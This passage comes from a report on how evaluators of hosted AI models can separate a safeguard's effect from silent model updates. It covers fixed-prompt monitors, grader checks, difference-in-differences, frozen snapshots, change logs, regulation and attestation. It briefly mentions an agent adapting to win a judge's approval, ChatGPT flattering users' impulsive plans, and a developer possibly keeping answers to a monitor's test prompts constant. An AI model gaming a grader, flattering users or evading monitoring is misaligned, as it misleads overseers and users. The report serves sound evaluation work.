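The three runs do not show whether the baseline fell before the May run, which would make July the right comparison, or after it, which would make March the right one. Averaging the two baselines gives a reduction of 5 points, which is correct if the baseline fell steadily but wrong if it fell in one step. If the May baseline was between the March and July rates, the best estimate of the filter's effect is between 2 and 8 points, before allowing for sampling error.

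Even without the July run, the evaluator could have reported how much drift would overturn the result. The confidence interval for the March-to-May difference starts at 4.8 points, so the filter's benefit would no longer be statistically significant if the baseline fell by at least that much between those runs. A fall of 8 points would account for the whole difference.

Economists call such a limit a breakdown value. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, recommend expressing it as a multiple of the largest change seen before the treatment. If the baseline had moved by 2 points between January and March, the limit of 4.8 would be 2.4 times that change. This calculation ignores the noise in the earlier change, which their full method takes into account. They also warn that a large multiple gives little reassurance if the treatment began at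 the same time as a severe recession. For a hosted model, the equivalent of the recession is a new version released in April.

The July run adds 1,000 requests to the original 2,000. The evaluator needs about 4,400 requests in each condition, or nearly 9,000 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the remaining 2-point effect if it is real. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) puts the price of a strong AI grader at about 0.16 cents for an item of around 600 tokens. At that rate, grading all the answers would cost about $14, plus the cost of generating them. At that price, most evaluators have little excuse for leaving out the second baseline.

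Repeating a baseline can miss a change that reverses between measurements. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026), GPT-4o judged an AI agent's answers while the agent adjusted its approach to win more often. Liu measured how far habits learned on one type of task carried over to another. The average carryover score was about 1.2 in May 2026, exactly zero in all eight runs of a repeat in June, and back to about 1.25 on 27 June. All the measurements used the same named snapshot. Someone who had measured only in May and on 27 June would have concluded that nothing had changed.

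Liu blames a silent update, but the evidence for this is weak. The requests went through intermediaries, and the last batch went through a different intermediary. The agent also chose its approaches partly at random, so the scores should have varied a little between runs. A score of exactly zero eight times in a row looks more like a fault in the experiment, such as replies that the software could not read.

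Switching between baseline and treatment more times makes it less likely that a coincidence explains the result. *Randomized Single-Case Experimental Designs in Healthcare Research* reports that guidelines require at least three opportunities to show an effect. A baseline-treatment-baseline design offers only two, because the condition changes twice. Adding a second treatment run provides the third.

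### Fixed prompts and saved answers

Calibration laboratories measure a known object alongside the unknown ones. In a technical note for the US National Bureau of Standards (1974), Joseph Cameron and Geraldine Hailes describe how the Bureau did this with gauge blocks, metal blocks of precisely known length. Staff compared two of the Bureau's own blocks in every session. If the difference between them was more than three standard deviations from its accepted value, the session failed the check.

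An evaluator can use a fixed set of prompts in the same way, sending them at regular intervals throughout the test and grading the answers by the same method each time. This assumes that any change that matters will also affect the answers to these prompts, so the set should include harmful requests like those in the main test. In a small trial with several Claude models, Chishti and colleagues found that performance stayed fairly stable from one model to the next on database and login code but got worse on tasks with strict formatting. They recommend scoring each category separately, because a single average can hide such a change.

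The number of prompts needed depends on the smallest change an evaluator wants to detect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI models grade school essays and compared successive versions of several of them. Regrading 20 essays detected four of five version changes at least 86% of the time, but the smallest change, 19 points on a scale of 1,000, required about 100 essays. A refusal gives less information than a score out of 1,000. An evaluator needs about 600 answers from before a change and 600 from after it to have an 80% chance of noticing that a harmful-compliance rate has fallen from 20% to 14%.

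Rerunning an ordinary significance test after every new result is common, but it causes false alarms. When Li simulated this practice, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets. The evaluator starts with an imaginary dollar and, before each result, bets part of the money that a change has occurred, at odds that would be fair if none had. If nothing changes, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, so the evaluator can check after every result and raise an alarm at $20.

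A change in the grader, rather than the model, might have set off the alarm. To tell which changed, Li has the current grader regularly rescore a set of saved answers that people have already labelled. An update to the tested model cannot alter these answers, so a lasting shift in their scores points to the grader. In one experiment, Li replaced the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash. With 200 saved answers and one rescored for every five new items, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 saved answers and one rescored for every 20 new items, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

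Having too few saved answers can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. When Li simulated a harsher grader with the smaller set, the apparent fall in quality triggered the main alarm long before the saved answers showed that the grader had changed. In 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset, the method wrongly attributed the fall to the product.

### One effect per version

Once the fixed prompts show when the system changed, the evaluator can split the main test at that date and report a separate effect for each version. This works only if both conditions ran throughout, the date is roughly right, and the system was stable before and after the change. If an update spreads over two weeks, both estimates will mix versions. The date should come from the fixed prompts because an evaluator who searches the main results for the biggest jump will find one even in random noise.

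A longer series of results allows for gradual drift as well. An interrupted time series fits a line to repeated measurements before a known event and asks whether the later ones depart from it. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, illustrate it with Italy's ban on smoking in public places in January 2005. The equation, as Lopez Bernal and colleagues (2020) later corrected it, is:

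outcome = b₀ + b₁ × T + b₂ × X + b₃ × (T − T₀) × X

T is time, T₀ is the date of the event, and X is 0 before the event and 1 after it. b₁ is the trend before the event, b₂ is the jump at the event, and b₃ is the change in the trend. The original version had T in place of T − T₀, so b₂ did not measure the jump. In the Italian data, hospital admissions for acute heart problems fell by about 11% when the ban began.

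An evaluator who tests a model every week could use this method to analyse a new filter without a concurrent control. The method assumes that the earlier trend would have continued without the filter, so it fails if the developer also updates the model in the week the filter starts. A similar worry applies to the Italian study, because hospitals had been introducing a new blood test for heart attacks. Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggest adding a series that the treatment could not have affected, or withdrawing the treatment to see whether the effect reverses.

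They also advise researchers to decide before looking at the results whether they expect a jump, a change of slope or both, since choosing the best-fitting pattern afterwards makes false findings more likely. An evaluator should likewise write down some rules before testing starts:

- how large a shift in the fixed prompts counts as a change
- how many more requests to send in each condition after a change
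- which results to leave out because they fall between the last normal check and the first abnormal one
- whether the headline result will be the effect on the latest version or the average over the test
- what to do if the developer withdraws a model

Sunkavalli's plan did not allow a substitute model, so when the provider restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, nobody could pick a replacement that gave more convenient results. The threshold for a change is harder to set, and Chishti and colleagues admit that they chose theirs by intuition.

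Splitting also requires many more requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in the filter's effect between the two versions, the evaluator needs about 1,570 requests in each condition on each version. That is nearly 6,300 in total, more than three times the original 2,000. If the evaluator can't run that many, requests are usually most useful on the version now in service.

### When the developer removes the baseline

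If a developer turns a phishing filter on for everyone, the evaluator can no longer test the model without it. A difference-in-differences analysis uses the change in a comparison group in place of the missing baseline. Roth and colleagues give the example of Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, which some states expanded and others did not. The estimated effect on insurance coverage is the change in the states that expanded Medicaid minus the change in those that didn't.

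Suppose, in an invented example, that compliance with phishing requests falls from 20% to 12% when the filter starts. Compliance with requests for weapons instructions, which the filter does not check, falls from 18% to 13% over the same period. The estimated effect is:

(12 − 20) − (13 − 18) = −3 points

This relies on parallel trends, the assumption that without the filter, phishing compliance would also have fallen by 5 points. If both rates would instead have fallen by the same percentage, the phishing rate without the filter would have been 20 × 13 ÷ 18 = 14.4%, and the effect is −2.4 points. Roth and colleagues point out that trends that are parallel on one scale are generally not parallel on the other.

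Researchers often check whether the two groups moved together before the treatment, but these checks can easily miss a problem. Roth and colleagues show that if the groups are drifting apart steadily and the test has a 50% chance of detecting the drift, a treatment with no effect can also have a 50% chance of appearing to work. They repeat an example from Ariella Kahn-Lang and Kevin Lang, in which boys and girls grow at similar rates until about 13 and then diverge. Boys have their bar mitzvahs at that age, but the bar mitzvahs don't cause the divergence.

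The check is even less informative for a hosted model. A model's answers to two kinds of request can be stable for months and then change quite differently with the next update, because the developer may have trained the new version specifically to refuse one of them. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) warns that a result can look robust when judged by past trends, even though another plausible assumption about the trend would change the conclusion. An evaluator should therefore repeat the calculation with several comparison categories and see how much the results differ.

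### An open-weight model alongside

Evaluators can also introduce drift by changing the software that sends requests, the code that reads the answers or the grader. To catch this, they can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and give it the same test at the same times as the hosted model. *The Moving Target* (2026) shows that they need to keep the same revision of the weights, numerical precision, sampling method, maximum answer length, prompt template, test questions and rule for answers that the software cannot read. Scores in that study did not carry over reliably from one release of a model family to the next, so a family name such as "Llama" does not identify the model precisely enough.

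If the open-weight model's rate changes, something on the evaluator's side has probably changed. If it stays the same while the hosted model's rate falls, the parts of the test that both models share are less likely to be the cause. A fault that affects only the hosted model, such as one in the code that connects to its API, could still go undetected.

The developer's updates never reach the downloaded copy of the open-weight model, so that model can't be used to detect them. Suppose the hosted model's rate falls from 20% to 12% after the filter starts, and the open-weight model's falls from 30% to 27%. Subtracting the 3-point fall from the 8-point fall leaves a fall of 5 points. This removes drift on the evaluator's side only if the drift affected both models equally. The remaining 5 points still combine the filter's effect with that of anything else the developer changed.

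This control would have been useful in Liu's study. If an open-weight judge running through the same software had also scored exactly zero in June, the fault would almost certainly have been in the experiment, not in GPT-4o. Liu planned such a test with a Llama model, estimating that it would cost about $50, but had not run it.

### Comparisons that are beyond repair

Suppose a 2024 paper reports that a hosted model carried out 20% of a set of harmful requests. The developer has since retired that model, and an evaluator gets 12% from its successor. If nobody tested the two side by side, the evaluator can repair only part of the comparison. If the old answers survive, the evaluator can score both sets with the current grader. If the paper also tested an open-weight model, the evaluator can retest that model to check for differences in software. The remaining gap is between two systems as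 served on two dates, and no analysis can determine how much of it comes from the weights, the system prompt or the filters.

Suppose an evaluator tested a safeguard only on the new version of a model and has a baseline only from the old one. If the developer no longer offers the new version without the safeguard, the evaluator can't measure the missing baseline. A comparison group can suggest a value for it, but nobody can check whether that value is right.

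An evaluator who knows a model is about to disappear should test it alongside its replacement while both are available. In Sunkavalli's study, the provider restricted Claude Sonnet 4 after it had graded all the Portuguese essays but none of the English ones, so the results lack its English grades.

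## Pinned versions, frozen snapshots and change logs

Developers could prevent many of the losses that evaluators cannot repair. They can let evaluators pin a version, freeze the whole served system for a study, or keep a dated log of changes. Clinical trials have a counterpart to each remedy, but the people who run a trial usually control the treatment, whereas evaluators of hosted models don't control the model they are testing.

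### Pinning a version

Makers of conventional medical AI, such as software that detects tumours in scans, usually lock the software before a trial begins. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, contrast this with off-the-shelf language models, which developers keep updating while a trial runs. Version pinning is the closest most outsiders can get to a locked model.

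In the filter example, an evaluator who pinned the old version would have found a harmful-compliance rate of 20% without the filter and 13% with it, however long the test lasted. Even a before-and-after comparison would have correctly shown a 7-point reduction for that version, as long as nothing else around the weights changed.

That condition may not hold, because developers' promises about snapshots don't reliably cover filters, routing or system prompts. Suppose the developer adds its own classifier during the test, and the pinned model's rate falls to 16% without the evaluator's filter and 11% with it. An evaluator who measured 20% without the filter before the developer added the classifier, and 11% with the filter afterwards, would report a 9-point reduction, although the filter now removes only 5 points. Pinning fixes the weights but not the other layers, so the evaluator still needs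 a concurrent control.

A precise result from a pinned version can also become outdated. The 7-point reduction remains correct for the old version after most customers have moved to the new one, where the filter produces a reduction of only 2 points. An evaluator who wants to know about the service people now use should also pin the new version and test the filter on both.

Eventually the developer retires the snapshot. Anthropic promises that a model will stay constant "for the lifetime of that ID", and each ID has its own retirement schedule. These lifetimes can be short compared with medical trials. The prostate cancer trial STAMPEDE was planned to run for about 20 years, whereas OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and has already taken it out of production. Once a snapshot is gone, nobody outside the company can replicate a result or add a missing control.

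Developers can keep a model's weights after they stop serving it. Anthropic said in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) that it would preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This prevents a permanent loss, but an evaluator can't query the model until somebody loads the weights onto suitable machines. To restore the service that customers used, the developer would also need to have kept the software, system prompt and filters that surrounded the model.

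### Freezing the whole system

A frozen snapshot would keep the filters, prompts and weights the same, much as a medical trial protocol fixes the control treatment for the length of the trial. Answers would still vary a little from run to run, and an agent that browses the web would still encounter changed pages, but drift would affect before-and-after comparisons far less.

The evaluator also has to choose the right pair of systems to compare. Suppose the developer freezes the old version without the filter, and the evaluator tests it on the same day as the current public service, which has the filter. The rate is 20% for the frozen version and 12% for the current service. Although the control is concurrent, the 8-point difference combines the effect of the filter with that of the update. To isolate the filter's effect, the evaluator must either add the filter to the frozen system or remove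 it from the current one. The combined difference could still be useful, for example to an auditor who wants to know how much the service has changed since its last inspection.

Keeping a frozen system available takes computing capacity that the developer could sell. Suppose a large model occupies 16 chips that rent for $2 an hour each. Running it around the clock costs about $23,000 a month, even if nobody sends a request. In ordinary service, thousands of customers share that cost. But a study rarely needs round-the-clock access. If the developer stores the system and starts it for one eight-hour session a week, the chips cost $256 a session. Engineers must also keep the old software working and reserve the same type of chip, and this may cost more than the chips themselves. Still, for a company that serves millions of people, expense alone is a weak reason to refuse to freeze a few systems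 for important safety studies.

### Keeping a known defect in service

The more serious objection is that freezing a system also preserves its faults. In medicine, once the RECOVERY trial had shown that dexamethasone saved lives, its leaders could not withhold the drug from control patients to keep the baseline stable.

Facebook would have faced a similar choice in 2020, because freezing the ranked feed would have meant exempting the control group from emergency measures against hate speech and calls for violence during a tense election. The exemption would also have put people outside the study at risk, since what the volunteers saw and reshared could affect them. Neither the company nor an ethics board seems likely to have approved that.

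Whether it is ethical to freeze a hosted AI model depends on who uses the frozen version. If OpenAI had frozen ChatGPT for a study in the last week of April 2025, its users would have kept receiving answers that encouraged their impulsive plans. But developers have a more convenient option than medicine does. They can fix the public service and keep the frozen version on a private research endpoint for approved evaluators. This removes most of the ethical objection, because no customer receives a worse product and the test prompts put nobody's health at risk.

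A private endpoint without filters could still give dangerous instructions to anyone who stole an evaluator's password, and an agent with internet access could damage other people's systems during a test. Studies with human participants also raise the medical problem again, because a volunteer who asks a frozen chatbot about depression can come to harm. Such a study needs somebody with the authority to end the freeze. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, some trials have an independent data monitoring committee that looks at results the researchers cannot yet see and may recommend changes to the protocol. A similar committee could decide when a defect in a frozen model has become too serious to leave in place.

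European rules already encourage private access. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises what companies that sign the EU's code of practice should give independent evaluators, including the "model version(s) with the fewest safety" mitigations and internal data such as the raw scores behind each token. A version with few mitigations is the baseline that evaluators lose when a developer turns on a safeguard for everyone. To use it as a control, they would also need the developer to keep it unchanged or update it at the same time as the version with safeguards.

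When evaluators use a private endpoint, the developer can tell who is testing, and the system behind it may not match the public one. Evaluators can check for differences by sending a fixed set of prompts to both endpoints at the start of the study and again later. If the first answers differ by more than ordinary noise, the private results may not apply to the system customers use. If the answers only begin to differ later, the size of the difference shows roughly how much the public service has changed.

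### What trial reports have to disclose

An evaluator with no pinned or frozen version needs at least the date of each change. Under item 10 of CONSORT 2025, the main international guideline for reporting randomised trials, authors should report important changes made after the trial began and give the reasons. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* adds that they should say when each change happened and distinguish planned changes from unplanned ones. Timing matters because a change made after researchers have seen the results is more likely to introduce bias.

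One example in the guideline is a set of eczema trials that raised their target size from 200 to 303 participants each. The researchers had planned to detect a 3-point difference on a symptom score, but new evidence suggested that a smaller difference mattered, so they needed more participants. Knowing the reason lets readers see that the trials were not enlarged to rescue a disappointing result.

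Researchers often don't disclose such changes. The guideline cites a comparison of 102 trials with their original protocols, in which 62% of the reports had changed, added or dropped at least one primary outcome. In another group of 48 trials, the figure was 40%. None of the 150 reports mentioned any changes.

Those researchers at least knew what they had changed. A reporting rule for researchers can't supply information that the developer has not given them. Guess and colleagues could have reported that Facebook had emergency measures in force, and under the CONSORT rule they should have, but they could not have given a full list of dates because the company had not supplied one.

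CONSORT-AI, the guideline's AI extension, covers versions more directly. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* recommends that authors state which version of the algorithm they used, whether earlier supporting studies used the same one, and whether it changed during the trial and, if so, how and why. The 2020 extension discusses systems that learn continuously from new data but excludes them from its recommendations, because medicine had no tangible examples yet. It also warns that even small software changes, intentional or not, could seriously affect safety, and says developers should document them.

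Few trial reports fully meet the CONSORT-AI item on versions. Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024) reviewed 65 trials in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*. The median trial met 90% of the whole checklist, but only 20% of trials stated the algorithm version. Ko and colleagues reviewed 74 reports of generative AI trials published up to April 2026, and 17 (23%) fully met the item. To do so, a paper had to answer every applicable question, including whether the version had changed, so more than 23% may have named a version. Papers that said they followed CONSORT-AI did no better on this item than the rest.

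A version name alone would not be enough. Ko and colleagues point out that a report can satisfy the item without letting readers identify what the participants used. Only 20 of the 74 reports gave the system prompt. Sampling settings also matter. In a simulation they cite, GPT-4o repeatedly diagnosed four emergency cases, and its accuracy with physical examination data fell from 100% at a temperature of 0 to 89.4% at a temperature of 1. They want reports to include the exact version, the date of use, the system prompt, the sampling settings and whether people reached the model through a website or an API.

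An evaluator can easily record the date of use without the developer's help. If a change log exists, a later reader can use that date to look up what the developer was changing at the time.

### Logging and planning changes

Bagchi and colleagues want the platforms themselves to record significant changes to their algorithms. Guess and colleagues preregistered their experiment, but platforms "do not register, let alone preregister" such changes. Bagchi and colleagues worry that a company that knew researchers were studying its algorithm could alter it to improve the company's image. They present no evidence that Meta did this, but without a record nobody outside the company could rule it out. They call for consistent, transparent disclosure of major changes and for independent audits, which they think the EU's Digital Services Act and a proposed US law could support.

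A useful log for a hosted model would need more detail than most release notes provide. For each change, it should say:

- when the change began and when it had reached all users
- which model names, regions and account types it affected
- whether it altered the weights, system prompt, filters, routing, sampling or software
- whether the developer's own tests found a difference in how the system handled harmful requests

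The developer also has to decide which changes to log. Logging every new fingerprint in OpenAI's service could produce hundreds of entries in two months, most of them probably irrelevant to safety. A better threshold would depend on behaviour. The developer could send a fixed set of harmful prompts after each change and log any shift above a stated size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the measured rate from 20% to 18%, it would need about 6,000 answers before the change and 6,000 after it. A company with its own servers could easily collect that many, though it is a lot for a university team. Small infrastructure changes could go into a weekly summary.

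A change log helps most when both conditions ran throughout, because the evaluator can then split the results at the date of the change. Even a perfect log would not recover a missing baseline.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how manufacturers of medical devices that contain AI can get approval for some changes before making them. A plan contains the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without another review, provided it follows the agreed methods and the modified device passes the agreed tests.

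The FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) describes an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its hypothetical plan allowed the manufacturer to retrain the software for speed, as long as it did not become worse at finding cancers or raise more false alarms than the plan permitted. Retraining made the software 20% faster with no detectable loss of accuracy, so the manufacturer could release the new version. The manufacturer also wanted to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, which required a new submission because the plan didn't mention it.

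FDA recommends that manufacturers explain how users will learn about changes to a device, for instance through a version history. A company that seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with an existing one must use the version that FDA authorised before any changes under the existing device's change control plan. This keeps the baseline fixed even if the product on sale has since improved.

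Developers of hosted models could borrow much of this for a safety evaluation. They could agree beforehand that they may retune the filters, state how they will test each change and promise to record the date. The approach has limits even in medicine, where these plans are optional and cover only specific changes that a manufacturer can test in advance. A developer can't specify the fix for a jailbreak that hasn't been found yet. It could still agree in the plan to fix the public service at once, tell the evaluators the same day and keep the earlier version on a private endpoint until they have finished a last set of baseline tests.

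### Legal duties when a model changes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of the models that need the most computing power. According to the California Legislature's analysis, these developers must publish a transparency report before they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The report includes the model's intended uses, types of output and general restrictions on use, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

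The act does not define "substantially modified". Large developers decide for themselves when a model has changed enough to need a new report, but they must explain how they decide in a published safety framework.

A retrained model could clearly qualify. A changed filter probably would not, because the act refers to a modified version of the model, and a filter is usually a separate program that runs before or after it. The duty to publish the framework might cover some cases. According to the National Law Review, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Dropping a safeguard that the framework describes could therefore become public, but retuning that safeguard would not change the framework's text. Ristea and Mavroudis describe the act as requiring developers to disclose and justify any "substantial modification"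 to an AI system, which is broader than what the act requires.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. Companies that sign it must run a full risk assessment before release and again when certain conditions arise, though they need not repeat the parts that still apply. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, one such condition is a significant update to an existing model. Between full assessments, companies run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a set time or when more users get access.

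Filters fit this scheme better, although the safety chapter applies to models, not whole AI systems. Its introduction says that risk assessments should take account of the surrounding software and computing resources, because these can affect how well safeguards work. Companies must re-examine their safety frameworks if they have reason to think that safeguards have become, or are likely to become, "materially less effective". That would cover a badly weakened filter but not a stricter one. Yet a stricter filter that cut the harmful-compliance rate from 20% to 14% mid-study would damage a before-and-after comparison just as much as a weaker one that raised the rate by 6 points.

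| | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | A "substantially modified" frontier model | A significant update or a material change in risk |
| Main duty | Publish a transparency report | Reassess the risks and report to the AI Office |
| Retrained weights | Count if the change is substantial under the developer's criteria | Count if they materially change the risks |
| Weaker filter | Probably doesn't count | Counts if safeguards become materially less effective |
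| Stricter filter | Probably doesn't count | Probably doesn't count |

The code requires companies to keep a changelog for their safety frameworks, with a version number, a date and an explanation for each update. But a framework describes how a company manages risk in general, so its changelog would not show when a filter changed. The AI Office, the European Commission's body for AI, gets unredacted access to the framework. Companies must also send the office a report on each model and update that report as the risks evolve, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Outside evaluators don't automatically get the same access.

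Both sets of rules focus on whether a model has become more dangerous, which is a reasonable priority for a regulator. An evaluator also needs to know about harmless changes and improvements, because they can bias an estimate just as badly.

### Proving that a system is the same

A change log is only as reliable as the company that writes it. Cryptographic attestation would let outsiders check for themselves whether a system had changed. It relies on hashes, short codes that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone alters the file, even slightly, the code almost certainly changes. Ristea and Mavroudis describe how a developer could apply the idea to a hosted model:

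1. The developer loads the weights and serving configuration into a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that shields a running program from outside interference.
2. The hardware produces a report that identifies the software, weights and configuration by their codes and links them to a signing key.
3. The system signs each answer with that key.
4. The evaluator checks the signature and compares the report with the one from the original test.

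If the attestation reports match, the evaluator can confirm that the answer came from the same configuration without seeing the weights. An auditor who tested a model before its release could check whether customers received the same system. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of nine major developers currently lets outsiders match an answer to the version the developer tested. Attestation would also reveal a change of configuration even if the developer recognised a monitor's test prompts and kept the answers to them constant, because it identifies the configuration rather than the behaviour.

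Ristea and Mavroudis acknowledge that the evaluator has to trust the developer to set up the protected environment honestly, and that attestation offers no protection if the developer controls the whole process that issues the reports. They also acknowledge that running large commercial models this way would require special hardware, a lot of engineering and a key-management system that doesn't yet exist for AI. Zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a developer prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model, are still being researched.

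A filter or router on a separate machine would also need its own attestation. Otherwise, the developer could change it while the report for the weights stayed the same. Another problem is that a harmless security patch produces a new report, just as a filter change that halves the harmful-compliance rate does. In a service with as many configurations as OpenAI's appears to have, an evaluator might see dozens of valid reports under one name and not know which differences mattered. A match is therefore very informative, but after a mismatch the evaluator has to run the tests again or ask the developer what changed. Attestation can show that an old system is gone, but it can't keep that system available.

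### Secrecy and its costs

Developers have good reasons to keep some changes secret. Meta told the academics in the 2020 project that details of its emergency measures might help adversaries, and the same applies to details of AI filters. If a log recorded that a developer had blocked a particular way of disguising requests for weapons instructions, attackers would learn that the method had worked until then, and perhaps what to vary. Logs can also reveal trade secrets, such as how a company divides traffic between models or how short of chips it is.

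These reasons justify omitting some details from a log, but they don't justify keeping no log. An evaluator who wants to split a test needs to know when a change happened and which layer it affected, but seldom how the new filter works. Software companies have a comparable system for security flaws. As Ristea and Mavroudis explain, each entry in the public CVE list gives a flaw an identifier and names the affected versions. Companies commonly withhold the details until they have a fix.

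A delay would often be acceptable for model changes too, because evaluators can divide their results after the test has ended. Meta could have given the academics a dated list of changes in 2021, after the election and its aftermath, and they would still have had two years to use it before they published. But an evaluator who learns of an update three weeks late may have lost the chance to test the old and new versions side by side.

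Change logs could follow SB 53's redaction rule for transparency reports. Orrick notes that developers may redact these reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions in the public version and keep the full text for five years. Readers of a change log redacted this way would at least know that something had changed on a given date, and a regulator or court could later find out what.

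Another way to handle secrets is to let a few outsiders see them. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees', and compared the six to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

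It is unclear whether either arrangement gives access to records of changes to the served system. METR's staff at Anthropic seem better placed to get them, since many employees of a software company can look up when a component changed. At OpenAI, access would depend on whether an assessor's agreed scope covers the systems that serve the models as well as the models.

Access doesn't guarantee that the public can check the findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers could see the conclusion but had to trust METR for much of the reasoning.

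That trade would be easier to accept for change records. Suppose an embedded evaluator confirmed that the filters on a named model had changed on 9 June and that the weights had not. Any outside team running a test that month could split its results at that date, and attackers would learn almost nothing about how the filters work.
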